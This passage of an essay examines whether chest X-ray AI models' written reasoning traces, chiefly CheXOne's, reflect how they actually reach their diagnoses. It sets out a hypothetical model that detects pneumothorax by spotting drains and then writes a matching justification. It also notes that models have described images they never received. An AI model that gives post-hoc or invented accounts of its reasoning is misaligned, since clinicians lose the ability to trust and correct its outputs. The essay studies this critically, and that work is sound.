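### Whether reading an X-ray requires written steps

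A trace is most likely to matter when the model can't do the task without it. If a calculation has too many steps for the model to complete internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. Barez and colleagues discuss this argument and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

Much of chest X-ray reading doesn't seem to be this kind of task. The pneumothorax classifiers described above write no text, and CheXOne answers most ReXVQA questions correctly without writing a reasoning trace.

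One of CheXOne's published examples shows how little a trace may add. When asked whether an X-ray was taken from the front, the back or the side, the model wrote that the lateral projection is evident because it provides a side view. "Lateral" means "from the side", so the trace only repeats the answer. CheXOne scored 99.8% on this task, and CheXagent, which writes no traces, did equally well.

Other tasks seem better suited to intermediate steps. To decide whether a heart is enlarged, a reader can measure its width, measure the width of the chest and compare the two. Describing a change between two X-rays requires a finding from each. A diagnosis may depend on several findings and the patient's history.

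But a model may not need to write out the steps that people take in a task. CheXOne correctly classified disease as improved, stable or worsened between two X-rays in 64.6% of cases, and CheXagent did so in 60.4% without writing a reasoning trace. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning, but a model can evidently come within about four percentage points of CheXOne's score without written steps.

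A model may need the extra text without depending on its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models solve problems, and others in which models trained on corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. The argument from necessity is therefore a reason to expect the trace to mediate the answer on harder tasks, but it can't replace a test that edits the trace, such as the one by Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues.

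### Whether checkable claims are enough

A trace may be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its diagnosis. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar training cases but justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can check the justification against the patient, and if it holds, the diagnosis has good support however the model reached it.

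Suppose a model detects pneumothoraces mainly by looking for a drain, and then writes a trace to match its answer. A radiologist checks the trace against the X-ray:

| X-ray | Trace and answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Drain and pneumothorax | "Pleural line visible", pneumothorax | Everything is correct |
| Drain, but the lung has re-expanded | "Pleural line visible", pneumothorax | There is no line, so the radiologist rejects the answer |
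| Pneumothorax, but no drain | "No pleural line", no pneumothorax | The radiologist finds the error only by searching the edge of the lung |

Radiologists can best check the trace in the second row, because it contains a specific claim about something that should be visible. The trace in the third row doesn't indicate a particular place to look, so to verify "no pleural line", they have to do the search that the model was supposed to help with.

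Cases in the first row do not reveal the shortcut. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax, 80 of them with a drain. The model detects 95% of the cases with a drain and 50% of those without, for a total of 76 + 10 = 86. A radiologist who checked the traces for those 86 could find every statement true and every diagnosis right. Of the 14 patients the model missed, 10 had no drain. These 10 most need a diagnosis because no one has treated them yet. A long run of correct traces might also make the radiologist less careful with the next one, which is a form of over-reliance.

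Some harms appear only when researchers compare groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women. The gap was significant when chest drains were left as they occurred in the data, but not when the researchers balanced the groups for drains. They concluded that much of the gap was caused by the classifiers using drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Such a gap could arise even if every statement in each patient's trace were true.

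To find such a pattern, a hospital needs to know which X-rays show a drain and compare the model's results with and without one. This takes extra work, because datasets often don't record drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate classifier to label drains in CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection, and discarded the X-rays on which the classifier was uncertain.

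### The comparison with radiologists

Radiologists may not meet the four conditions either. A radiologist may recognize a large effusion at a glance and write the sentence about the costophrenic angle afterwards. The report may also leave out something that influenced the judgment, such as a colleague's remark or the sight of a drain. If hospitals accept those reports, it may seem unfair to ask more of CheXOne.

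The comparison holds for the report as a medical document. Its findings are evidence for the impression, and other doctors can use them without knowing the order in which the radiologist thought of them. By the same standard, an AI draft must be accurate and include what matters to be a good report, but it doesn't need a faithful trace.

The comparison between a trace and a radiology report fails when developers present the trace as the model's decision-making process, because radiologists don't present their reports that way. Hospitals trust radiologists because they have trained for years, hold a license and have to answer for mistakes, not because their reports describe their thoughts accurately. An attending who doubts a resident's finding can also ask about it, and can usually assume that the resident looked at the image. A fluent trace doesn't justify that assumption, since VLMs have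 described X-rays they never received.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a stricter standard than people. First, in critical fields, people's statements can be checked against other evidence, such as documents and licensing, but researchers often use traces without any such check. Second, training can separate a model's stated reasoning from its actual reasoning, even by accident, and people don't normally receive such training. Third, researchers are free to examine a model's internal activity, whereas inspecting people's thoughts without limit is wrong.

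The first reason is weaker when a radiologist reviews every draft, because the radiologist can check the text against the X-ray. But that check can confirm only what the trace says about the patient, not whether it gives the model's reason. The second reason applies to CheXOne to some extent, since its training traces presented findings from a written report as direct observations.

The third has practical limits. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that detailed methods for examining a model's internal activity take a lot of resources and are hard to apply to large models. CheXOne is small and its weights are public, so it suits these methods better than most models do. Researchers can also test it without examining its internal activity, by removing a drain from an image and running the model again. The model then reads the edited image with no memory of the first reading, which a radiologist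 can't do.
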